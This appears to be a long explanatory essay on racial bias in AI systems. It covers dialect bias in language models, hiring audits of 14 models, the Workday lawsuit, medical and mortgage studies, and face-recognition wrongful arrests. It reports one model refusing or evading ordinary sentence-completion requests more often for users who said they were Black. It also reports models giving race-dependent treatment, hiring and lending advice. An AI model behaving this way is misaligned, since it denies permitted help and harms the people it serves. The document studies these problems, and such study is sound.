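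The same thing happens when a prompt names groups of people. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) converted existing bias tests into two forms. For example, a model had to say whether a school should hire Mary, or choose between Mary and James. Across tests of gender, race and religion, models that were nearly neutral about individuals often showed strong preferences when they had to choose. One race test, which asked who had probably written a toxic sentence, was an exception, because the models leaned more strongly towards white people when they considered one group at a time.

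These prompts deliberately left out the facts needed for a correct answer. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added those facts, the models were no longer significantly more biased when choosing between two people than when judging each alone. It is therefore risky to have a model rank applicants who are about equally qualified, and less risky when one clearly fits the job better.

### Naming a race and naming a dialect

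Hofmann and colleagues found that models gave more favorable answers when the prompt named Black people. Kondapally and colleagues found what looks like the opposite when models rated tweets side by side. Telling DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini which tweet was in AAE increased their bias. When the models rated tweets separately, the label made little difference or even reduced the bias.

A study of German dialects is consistent with the later result. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to match adjectives and life choices, such as jobs and homes, to two writers, one using standard German and the other a regional dialect such as Bavarian. Some prompts contained a sample of each person's writing, and others only a label for it. Where the two kinds of prompt gave significantly different results, the label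 produced more bias in 70% of the comparisons for adjectives and 88% for life choices.

A difference in prompts explains most of the disagreement with Hofmann, whose prompts named a race while the later ones named a way of speaking. Developers have good reason to make models careful around the word "Black", but they probably think of "dialect" as a sensitive word far less often.

Models' caution about the word "Black" doesn't always help Black users, however. The extra refusals that Haq and Saldías found for users who introduced themselves as Black all came from one model, Gemma 3 12B, which refused them 7.5 percentage points more often than users who introduced themselves as white. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. The task was to complete sentence fragments, so the model may sometimes just have been confused. But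 for 706 of the fragments, it answered some users and evaded others, which confusion about the fragments doesn't easily explain.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for covert bias that survives safety training. They compared models before and after alignment, the training that makes a model follow human values. In ambiguous contexts, the aligned models represented race less in the early stages of processing and showed more racial bias in word-association tests. The researchers think that a model that does not represent race fails to trigger the safeguards it has learned. In support of this, bias fell when they altered the models' internal activity to represent race more strongly.

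### Size, reasoning and bias

The German study also has the most consistent results on model size. Bui and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. When the models read samples of dialect, the larger one was more biased in 18 of the 20 significant comparisons for adjectives and in all 22 for life choices.

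This is evidence about dialect, not race. Bavarian speakers are not a racial group, and the stereotypes concern rural and uneducated people. The findings bear on AAE only to the extent that models treat it and German dialects alike. The scoring may also favour small models, because random answers average zero on the study's scale, so a model that can barely do the task can look fair. Garbled text does not explain the bias, since on every trait except friendliness the models were more biased against dialect than against standard German with random errors.

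For race itself, Marcuzzi and colleagues studied 12 models from several families. When models had to choose between racial groups, larger ones had wider gaps on three of five tests, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.84. The relation was not significant on the other two tests, or on any of the five when models judged one group at a time. The correlations measure how strong a preference is, not which group it favours. In one of the three tests, the models tended to prefer the historically disadvantaged group, so a wider gap there can mean stronger favouritism towards Black people.

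Results for images are mixed too. *Melange* (2026) tested 23 vision-language models and found that most became less fair when a question moved from text to an image. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, this drop in fairness shrank steadily with size, from 0.345 in the smallest model to 0.098 in the largest. The InternVL3.5 family showed no clear trend, and its 38-billion-parameter model had the largest drop of all.

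Unlike older models, many newer ones also reason at length before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this greatly reduced implicit bias in GPT and Claude models, but not significantly in Gemini or Llama. But Marcuzzi and colleagues found that in open models, reasoning step by step strengthened the preferences that appeared in forced choices. The studies used different tests and different models, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

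A model can also get better at a dialect without becoming fairer to its speakers. In Hofmann's tests, larger models predicted AAE text more accurately, but some also showed stronger stereotypes about AAE speakers. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tests newer models but measures only their skill with the dialect. Human judges clearly preferred replies from a small GPT model to those from Gemini Flash, and having Gemini reason first improved its replies only slightly.

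Making models larger looks like a poor way to reduce covert bias on its own, but the evidence that it makes racial bias worse is weaker than the headline findings suggest, because it comes from old models, German dialects and forced-choice tests. Törnberg tested three sizes each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and charted the dialect gaps of every model, but did not analyse them by size.

### What standard bias tests miss

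One of the most widely used tests is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which has about 58,000 questions. Each question is about a short story that comes in two versions. The first leaves out the answer. For example, the story might describe an old man and a younger man talking in a park, and the question might be which of them has trouble remembering things. The right answer is "unknown", and a biased model picks the old man. The second version includes the answer, to test whether the model follows a stereotype instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported BBQ results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models.

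BBQ's questions include explicit labels for each person's group, so a model can score well by being careful when those words appear. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the labels with hints, such as "prays five times a day" for a Muslim. On questions that don't give enough information to answer, open models showed more than six times as much bias with hints as with labels. That figure excludes race because the volunteers who checked the racial hints, such as blue eyes for white people, did not agree often enough on what they implied.

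Race seems to follow the same pattern. Haq and Saldías describe earlier research in which GPT-4 showed almost no bias on BBQ but clear bias in indirect tests, especially about race. Larger models tended to show more bias in the indirect tests.

The "unknown" option can also hide bias. In the side-by-side version of BBQ that Marcuzzi and colleagues used for gender, ten models chose the neutral answer between 80% and 99.7% of the time. In other tests, the models' non-neutral answers were about as lopsided as before. A model has no neutral option when a company asks it to rank 50 applicants.

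A good BBQ score is therefore evidence that a model avoids open stereotyping, but little evidence of how it treats a person who writes in AAE. Independent tests of dialect bias also lag behind new releases. Törnberg's tests, among the most recent, cover models released in 2025 or earlier.

### From test prompts to real decisions

The trials in Hofmann's study are weak evidence of how often real defendants would be harmed, because the models judged each defendant from an unrelated tweet, with no real evidence. The study also compared the probabilities of two words, such as "convicted" and "acquitted", whereas a chatbot in ordinary use could decline to answer. Marcuzzi's results suggest that bias is strongest when models lack real evidence, so a full case file or a detailed application would probably leave less room for it.

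The dialect also has to appear in the text the model receives. Many people who speak AAE at home write job applications in standard English, so Törnberg's hireability gap of −0.305 would not affect them. It could if an employer's software processes interview transcripts or applicants' social media posts, which Hofmann and colleagues say is already happening.

These studies also don't show that models are more prejudiced than the people they might replace. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English rather than standard English. We can't say whether people or models are more prejudiced without a test that gives both the same task.

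Bias found in tests is most likely to translate directly into harm when the model's task is to judge the text itself, as in content moderation. In Törnberg's experiment, 18 of 19 models were more likely to label an angry or confrontational message toxic when it was written in AAE than in standard English, by 9.1 percentage points on average. A platform that deleted every message labeled toxic by a model with this average gap would delete about nine more of every hundred such messages if they were written in AAE.

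## Does AI disadvantage racial minorities in hiring, lending and medicine?

Language models don't consistently disadvantage job applicants whose names are common among Black Americans. In a large test from 2026, most newer models slightly favoured these applicants. Studies of mortgages and medical advice have found clearer signs of bias against Black people, but they used older models. Hiring is where AI is easiest to compare with the people it might replace, because economists have measured employers' discrimination for decades.

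### Discrimination by human employers

Researchers' main method is the paired-résumé audit. They send employers otherwise identical applications under names associated with different groups, then compare how often each group gets a reply. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran the best-known audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black names, a gap of only 3.2 percentage points because callbacks were rare for everyone.

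Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies in a much larger audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Black names lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination by employers was widespread and had changed little over time. A biased screening tool can therefore still be fairer than the people it replaces.

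### An audit of 14 language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated Kline's audit with language models in place of employers. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

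This gave 24,024 pairs per model. Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the result:

race gap = (pairs where only the white candidate got a yes − pairs where only the Black candidate did) / all pairs

GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers for the two candidates in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The white candidate got the interview in 953 of these and the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. Kline and colleagues found almost exactly the same gap in their audit of employers. Gao and colleagues cite a smaller gap of 1.6 points from that audit, after adjustment for employer and occupation.

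The 13 newer models gave very different results. In this table, a positive gap favours white names and a negative gap favours Black names:

| Model | Race gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.61 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 |
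| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) |

Claude 3 Haiku and gpt-oss-120b also had no significant gap. The results for Grok and Gemini are not significant after a correction for testing 14 models at once. That leaves seven models that clearly favoured Black names and one that clearly favoured white names.

The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence for the newer generation is good, since the models come from eight developers and none of them significantly favoured white names, but the evidence for the older generation comes from a single model. It is unclear how far the results apply to the most capable systems, because many of the models were small or cheap versions and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newest OpenAI models.

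The same test has been run on three successive OpenAI releases, which is rare in this field. The gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names in May 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in July 2024, and was close to zero in March 2026. On this measure, racial bias shrank while the models became more capable. Better training is a plausible explanation, but it is unproven because the models also differ in size and purpose.

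Another limit is that the models were given only the company, job title, location and date for each job, with no description of the work. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that models can be more biased when they lack the facts needed for a decision, so a full advertisement might produce smaller gaps.

### Why audits of language models disagree

Several earlier audits found that models favoured white applicants. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan reported in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) that three models significantly favoured white names in 85% of comparisons. Keita and colleagues describe another study, of about 361,000 résumés, in which a GPT model gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to women. In a third study, models favoured white applicants over Hispanic applicants.

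Other studies are closer to the newer result. A team including Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School had models assess applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate differences that tended to favour women and minority candidates. In a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

The age of the models explains part of the disagreement. Early audits often tested GPT-3.5, which was the only model to favour white names in Gao's audit. But age can't explain all of it, because Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had no significant gap.

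The task also matters. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models rather than chatbots. Embedding models convert each text into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. They usually don't go through the training that teaches chatbots to avoid discriminating, so they may reproduce more of the bias in their training text. If an employer uses an embedding model to choose which résumés a chatbot sees, the first step could be biased even if the second is not.

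The same model can give different results depending on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions against bias worked in bare test prompts but failed when the prompts included realistic context, such as details about the company. Keita and colleagues cite a study of hiring emails in which acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of the prompt. An audit that uses a single prompt, as Gao's did, can't measure how much its result depends on the wording.

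Keita's own experiment tested salary estimates instead of interview decisions. The researchers took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of gender (two) and racial or ethnic group (six), with the same work history, education and skills. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) then estimated what each candidate should earn.

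Men received higher estimates than women in every combination of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%. The results for race were much less consistent. For the ordinary recruiter role, the researchers compared each pair of racial groups separately for men and women, making 30 comparisons per model. The differences were significant in 19 comparisons for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for DeepSeek, five for Mistral and none for Llama. On average, Asian candidates ranked highest and white and Native American candidates lowest.

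That ranking is weak evidence about race itself. To signal a candidate's background, the researchers gave each group different affiliations and sometimes added a language. A recruiter could value some of these for their own sake. In a separate check, models identified the white versions as white in only 8% of answers, mostly because they answered that the race was unclear. The white versions may therefore have ranked low partly because they gave no clear sign of a minority background.

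Results can even reverse depending on how an applicant's race is indicated, as they did in Törnberg's tests of names and dialect. Most résumé audits change only the name, so a model that passes one could still treat an applicant worse because of how they write or speak.

### Is favouring Black names a correction or a new bias?

An employer whose staff match the average in Kline's audit favours white names by 2.1 points. If it replaced those staff with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the model behaved as it did in Gao's test, the employer would favour Black names by 0.7 points.

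One view is that this is a welcome correction. The new gap is a third the size of the old one, and Black applicants still face discrimination at other employers, so a small advantage at one company offsets only part of what they lose elsewhere. Candidates with identical résumés may also differ in ability. If discrimination makes it harder for Black candidates to get good jobs, those who reach the same position may have had to be better.

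Gao and colleagues take the opposite view, that a screening tool fails the basic requirement of equal treatment if it systematically favours either group. A white applicant who loses an interview because of a name isn't responsible for discrimination at other companies. The advantage is also poorly targeted, because it goes equally to applicants at fair and unfair employers and its size depends on the software. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names about five times as strongly as GPT-4o mini did.

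I would call the models' preference for Black names a new bias, because no relevant difference between the candidates justifies it and nobody chose its size for a reason. But a smaller bias is still better than a larger one. Six of the seven models that clearly favoured Black names had smaller gaps than the human average, and several other models had almost none, so an employer could often reduce both kinds of unfairness by picking a different model.

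### Do recruiters follow biased advice?

Employers often say that software only advises and people make the decisions. This protects applicants only if people notice and resist bad advice. Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues tested whether people do in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). In their experiment, 528 people screened candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system, and the researchers controlled which racial group the system preferred.

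Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose equally qualified candidates of different races at about the same rate. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, people also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

Professional recruiters choosing their own future colleagues might have taken more care than these participants did. The participants also knew they were taking part in a study, which may explain why, unlike the employers in field audits, they showed no racial preference without AI. Still, the result fits Obermeyer's hospital study, where doctors corrected little of the bias in an algorithm's scores. Human review seems to be a weak safeguard when reviewers see the recommendation before they form their own opinion.

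### The case against Workday

Who really makes a hiring decision is central to a lawsuit against Workday, an American company that sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

A July 2024 court order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), recounts Mobley's claim that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them, although he met the requirements. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have revealed his race even though the software included no question about it.

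Judge Rita Lin had dismissed the original lawsuit in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to rewrite it, according to the timeline in Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In July she rejected the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose but let Mobley continue to claim disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools, since employers can't escape responsibility by handing hiring to someone else.

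At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decide only whether they would plausibly support a case, so none of this was a finding that the software is biased.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined, but because the claim is about age, their number is not evidence of racial bias.

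In the most recent major ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin decided that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let stand a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the accusations and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

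In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent much larger groups of applicants, including Black applicants. They said employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) attributes these figures to testimony from a Workday witness.

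In those figures, about 92% of applications did not lead to an offer. If every application had the same independent chance of success, roughly one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. That is unlikely for any one person, but among millions of applicants it would happen to many without any discrimination, and more often to people applying for competitive jobs. A comparison of how the software scored Black and white applicants with similar qualifications would be much better evidence of discrimination than Mobley's rejections.

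Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request on 10 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

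If the comparison is accurate, the rejections are weaker evidence that the software is biased. But the comparison can't rule out bias, because applications usually end in rejection or silence with or without the tool. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software disadvantages Black applicants.

### When many employers use the same tool

As with the hospital algorithm, a bias in one hiring tool can affect applicants at every organisation that uses it. Even an unbiased tool can cause the same people to be rejected everywhere. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use the same tool with the same settings, they all reject the same half.

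The average applicant gets five rejections either way. What changes is how the rejections are distributed, because with a shared tool half of the applicants have no chance at any of the ten companies. Now suppose that employers reject 60% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants:

| How the ten employers decide | White applicants rejected by all | Black applicants rejected by all |
|---|---|---|
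| Independently | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Five use one tool, five use another | 25% | 36% |
| All use the same tool | 50% | 60% |

The two tools in the middle row make independent decisions. Sharing a tool increases the gap between the groups from half a percentage point to ten points, although the ratio between them falls from about six to 1.2. It also removes a second chance that applicants have today. Kline's audit found that discrimination varied a lot between companies, so a Black applicant rejected by one employer might be treated fairly by the next.

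Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Companies also advertise different jobs, and a good tool should not reject the same people for all of them.

Models from different suppliers may be less independent than they appear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing among the wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even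 when they came from different developers.

Progress could make this harm worse. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may fall on the same people more often. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in commercial systems for tasks such as recognising speech and images. Individual systems improved over time, but this rarely reduced the share of cases that every available system got wrong. Neither study measured how often real applicants are shut out of a whole job market, which would require linking one person's applications across many employers.

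### Medical advice from language models

In medicine, researchers usually give a model the same case several times and change only the patient's race. If the model recommends different treatment for different groups, that doesn't by itself show which group is worse off, because more treatment is not always better.

Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude gave four models ten psychiatric cases in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). One version of each case stated that the patient was African American, one implied it and one left race out. The diagnoses hardly changed, but the models often proposed worse treatment when race was stated or implied. For example, two models left out medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) when the case stated the patient's race, and another suggested guardianship for patients with depression.

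Google's Gemini showed the least bias, and NewMes-15, a smaller model adapted for medicine, showed the most. Ten cases show that such errors happen but are too few to estimate how often. The ratings also depended on experts' judgement of what counted as biased. Models can answer differently from one attempt to the next, so single examples are hard to interpret.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. Each case appeared in 32 versions: a neutral one with no personal description, and 31 that identified the patient by characteristics such as race, income, housing and sexuality. The researchers compared the models' more than 1.7 million answers with doctors' judgements and with the models' answers to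 the neutral version.

Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the doctors considered appropriate. They also more often recommended advanced scans for patients described as rich, and basic tests or none for those described as poor.

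In the psychiatric study, the danger for Black patients was worse treatment, while here it is partly unnecessary treatment, which can injure patients and cost them money. Calling the models biased "against" Black patients hides this important difference. In both studies, though, race changed the advice when the medical facts stayed the same.

These experiments measure what a model recommends, and a doctor might reject the recommendation. They also deliberately state or signal race. This is less artificial in medicine than in lending, because real medical notes often include the patient's race, while American lenders are not allowed to base decisions on it.

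### Mortgage decisions

Bowen, Price and colleagues tested language models' lending decisions in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They took data from real American mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked the models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

The models recommended rejecting Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. The gap was largest for applicants with low scores and for risky loans, where the decision was least clear. The disparity appeared in several generations of models from three developers.

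The researchers then added an instruction to make the decisions without bias. This simple change eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

The instruction may not work as well outside the experiment. The prompts named the applicant's race, so it was clear what the model should ignore. A lender's files are more likely to contain proxies for race, such as addresses, which the instruction may not cover. In hiring, Karvonen and Marks found that similar instructions stopped working once the prompts became more realistic.

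Most of the concern about automated lending predates language models, and some of it is about systems that are not given applicants' race. *Predictably Unequal?*, a 2022 study of American credit markets cited by Gao and colleagues, found that machine learning predicted defaults more accurately than older methods but widened the differences between racial groups, because some groups gained more from the better predictions than others.

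## Why has face recognition led to wrongful arrests?

Face recognition has led to wrongful arrests mainly because police treated a computer's list of look-alikes as if it had identified a suspect. Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested this way in the United States are Black. The software may explain part of that, since many algorithms confuse Black and Asian faces more often than white ones. But officers also ignored evidence that pointed away from the people they arrested.

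### How a face search works

1. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera.
2. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes it.
3. It compares this template with those of all the photos in a gallery, such as mugshots and driving licence pictures, and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It returns either every photo that scores above a fixed threshold or a ranked list of the highest scores, however low they are.
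5. A person looks at the results and decides whether any of them shows the suspect.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that tests these algorithms, explains step 4's two options in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). Thresholds suit automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, where people rarely check the result. Ranked lists suit police investigations, where people are supposed to check every candidate.

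Without a score threshold, a search always returns somebody. If the offender is not in the gallery, every candidate is an innocent person selected for looking like the offender. The scores are also easy to misread. Developers use different scales, and NIST warns that a score is not the probability of a match.

### Look-alikes in a large gallery

The false match rate is how often the software says that two different people are the same person. For a search with a threshold, a simple estimate is:

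false matches per search = people in the gallery × false match rate

Suppose a gallery holds 5 million people from each of two groups, and the false match rate is 1 in a million within group A and 1 in 100,000 within group B. A search for someone from group A returns about 5 innocent people from that group, and a search for someone from group B returns about 50. The example leaves out false matches between groups because they are usually rarer.

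Even with a low false match rate, a police face search can produce many false matches because it compares one face with millions of images. Apple claims a rate of about 1 in a million for unlocking a phone by face, according to Grother (2026) in *Face Recognition*, but a phone compares a face only with its owner's. Florida's police gallery held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so the same rate would produce about 38 false matches per search.

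Now suppose developers halve both false match rates, while police double the gallery and triple the number of searches:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in the gallery, per group | 5 million | 10 million |
| Searches, per group | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| False matches per search, group A | 5 | 5 |
| False matches per search, group B | 50 | 50 |
| Total false matches, group A | 5,000 | 15,000 |
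| Total false matches, group B | 50,000 | 150,000 |

The software is twice as accurate, but total false matches have tripled, as the harm formula predicts. Police can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but then they miss more offenders. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that some search algorithms don't compare faces one pair at a time, so their error rates must be measured directly.

### Are the racial gaps shrinking?

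The best-known early study, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial systems that guess whether a face is male or female. The systems were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but never for more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising them, so the study was not direct evidence about police searches.

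NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that many algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in China had no such gap for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data are part of the cause.

False matches are more common for some groups even in good photos, possibly because the training data contained too few faces from those groups. Bad photography is not the main explanation, since NIST finds that poor lighting of dark skin mostly causes the opposite error, in which the software fails to connect two photos of the same person.

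NIST's more recent results vary widely between algorithms. Its 2025 guide uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. In one result it highlights, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for eastern European women. In another, they were 19 times as common for West African women. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women.

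The first two ratios partly reflect who was in the gallery. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within her own group. Dividing the East Asian ratio by 3.4 reduces it to about 60. The gallery held 10,675 West African women, so the same adjustment raises their ratio from 19 to about 50.

In a recent talk, NIST's Patrick Grother showed one algorithm whose false match rate for men aged 20 to 35 still differed widely by region. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for eastern Europe and between 1 in 1,550 and 1 in 3,700 for the other regions marked on his chart, which is 6 to 15 times as high.

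The gaps therefore seem to have become small for some of the best algorithms. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* also reports very small gaps for the top-ranked ones. There is much less evidence that the gaps have shrunk for a typical algorithm, and police don't necessarily use the best or newest software.

In December 2025 the UK Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the algorithm that police used to search the Police National Database. At one of the lower match thresholds, searches for people who were not in the set of photos being searched produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent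 tests.

A higher threshold would have reduced the gap in the old system. Police chiefs ordered one, then reversed the decision the next month because forces complained of getting fewer leads, according to documents obtained by the *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were presumably useful, but the reversal left Black and Asian people with more of the false matches.

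These percentages apply to searches with a threshold. An American officer who asks for a ranked list gets candidates whatever the suspect's race. A biased algorithm can still do harm in such a search by giving innocent Black people higher scores, which make a false match look more convincing.

### How many wrongful arrests are known?

The best current count of wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States is at least 16. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the people arrested, counted 15 in its July 2026 court filing, *First Amended Complaint*. That filing does not mention Alain Vizcay Osorio, the plaintiff in the Kentucky case described below. Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026.

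No source gives an exact racial breakdown. In 2024 the ACLU knew of at least seven wrongful arrests and said that nearly all involved Black people. By April 2026 it knew of 14, and "most" involved Black people, according to Yu and Wessler in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*. Some of the people in the newer cases are white, including Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

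Most of the people wrongfully arrested in the 16 cases were Black, compared with about 14% of the US population. One possible reason is that face recognition has higher false match rates for Black people. Another is that Black people are overrepresented in mugshot galleries because police arrest them more often, a problem that also affects predictive policing. Police may also run more searches for Black suspects. Sixteen cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

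The number of known cases has doubled since 2024, but that doesn't show that wrongful arrests are accelerating. The 14 cases on the April list are spread quite evenly by date of arrest: two in 2019, one in 2020, two in each year from 2021 to 2024, and three in 2025. Many took a long time to become public, so more arrests from recent years may still come to light. Police arrested Williams in June 2021, for example, and her case became public almost five years later.

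Known cases are also an incomplete sample because defendants often don't learn that police used face recognition. The AI Incident Database summarises a *Washington Post* investigation that found police departments had failed to disclose its use. A person who doesn't know about the search can't challenge it, and someone who accepts a plea deal may never find out. People who clear their names probably have unusually good alibis, such as living in another state. Someone who lives near the crime scene and was home alone at the time would find it much harder to prove their innocence.

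### How a look-alike became a suspect

Robert Dillon, a white crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, lives more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach. In November 2023 a man there tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him. Dillon's lawsuit describes what happened next:

1. An officer used a phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was in partial shadow and turned away from the camera.
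2. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office had the picture run through face recognition and reported a "93% match" with Dillon.
3. The lead investigator phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose.
4. Police showed six photos to the restaurant's manager, who had been busy during the incident. She picked Dillon.
5. Licence plate readers found no trace of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the crime.

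The investigator told the judge about the 93% match and the manager's choice, but left out the phone call, the licence plate search and the manager's description of the suspect as a regular customer. Dillon was unlikely to be a regular customer because he lives 300 miles away. Police never showed the photos to the girl, and they apparently never asked McDonald's who had paid for the suspect's order. They arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. This account is based on Dillon's allegations, not on court findings.

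The manager's choice was not independent of the software's match. Police usually fill a photo line-up with people who resemble their suspect. If software has chosen that suspect for resembling the offender, the suspect will probably look more like the offender than anyone else in the line-up. A witness who picks that person may only be repeating the software's mistake. The ACLU says this happened in more than half of the 15 cases.

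The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs Florida's main face search system, told ABC News that its training makes clear that results are leads and "never 'matches'" (*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest*, 2026), and it blamed the officer. Dillon at first sued the Pinellas sheriff too, but his amended complaint drops the sheriff and no longer specifies which system produced the match.

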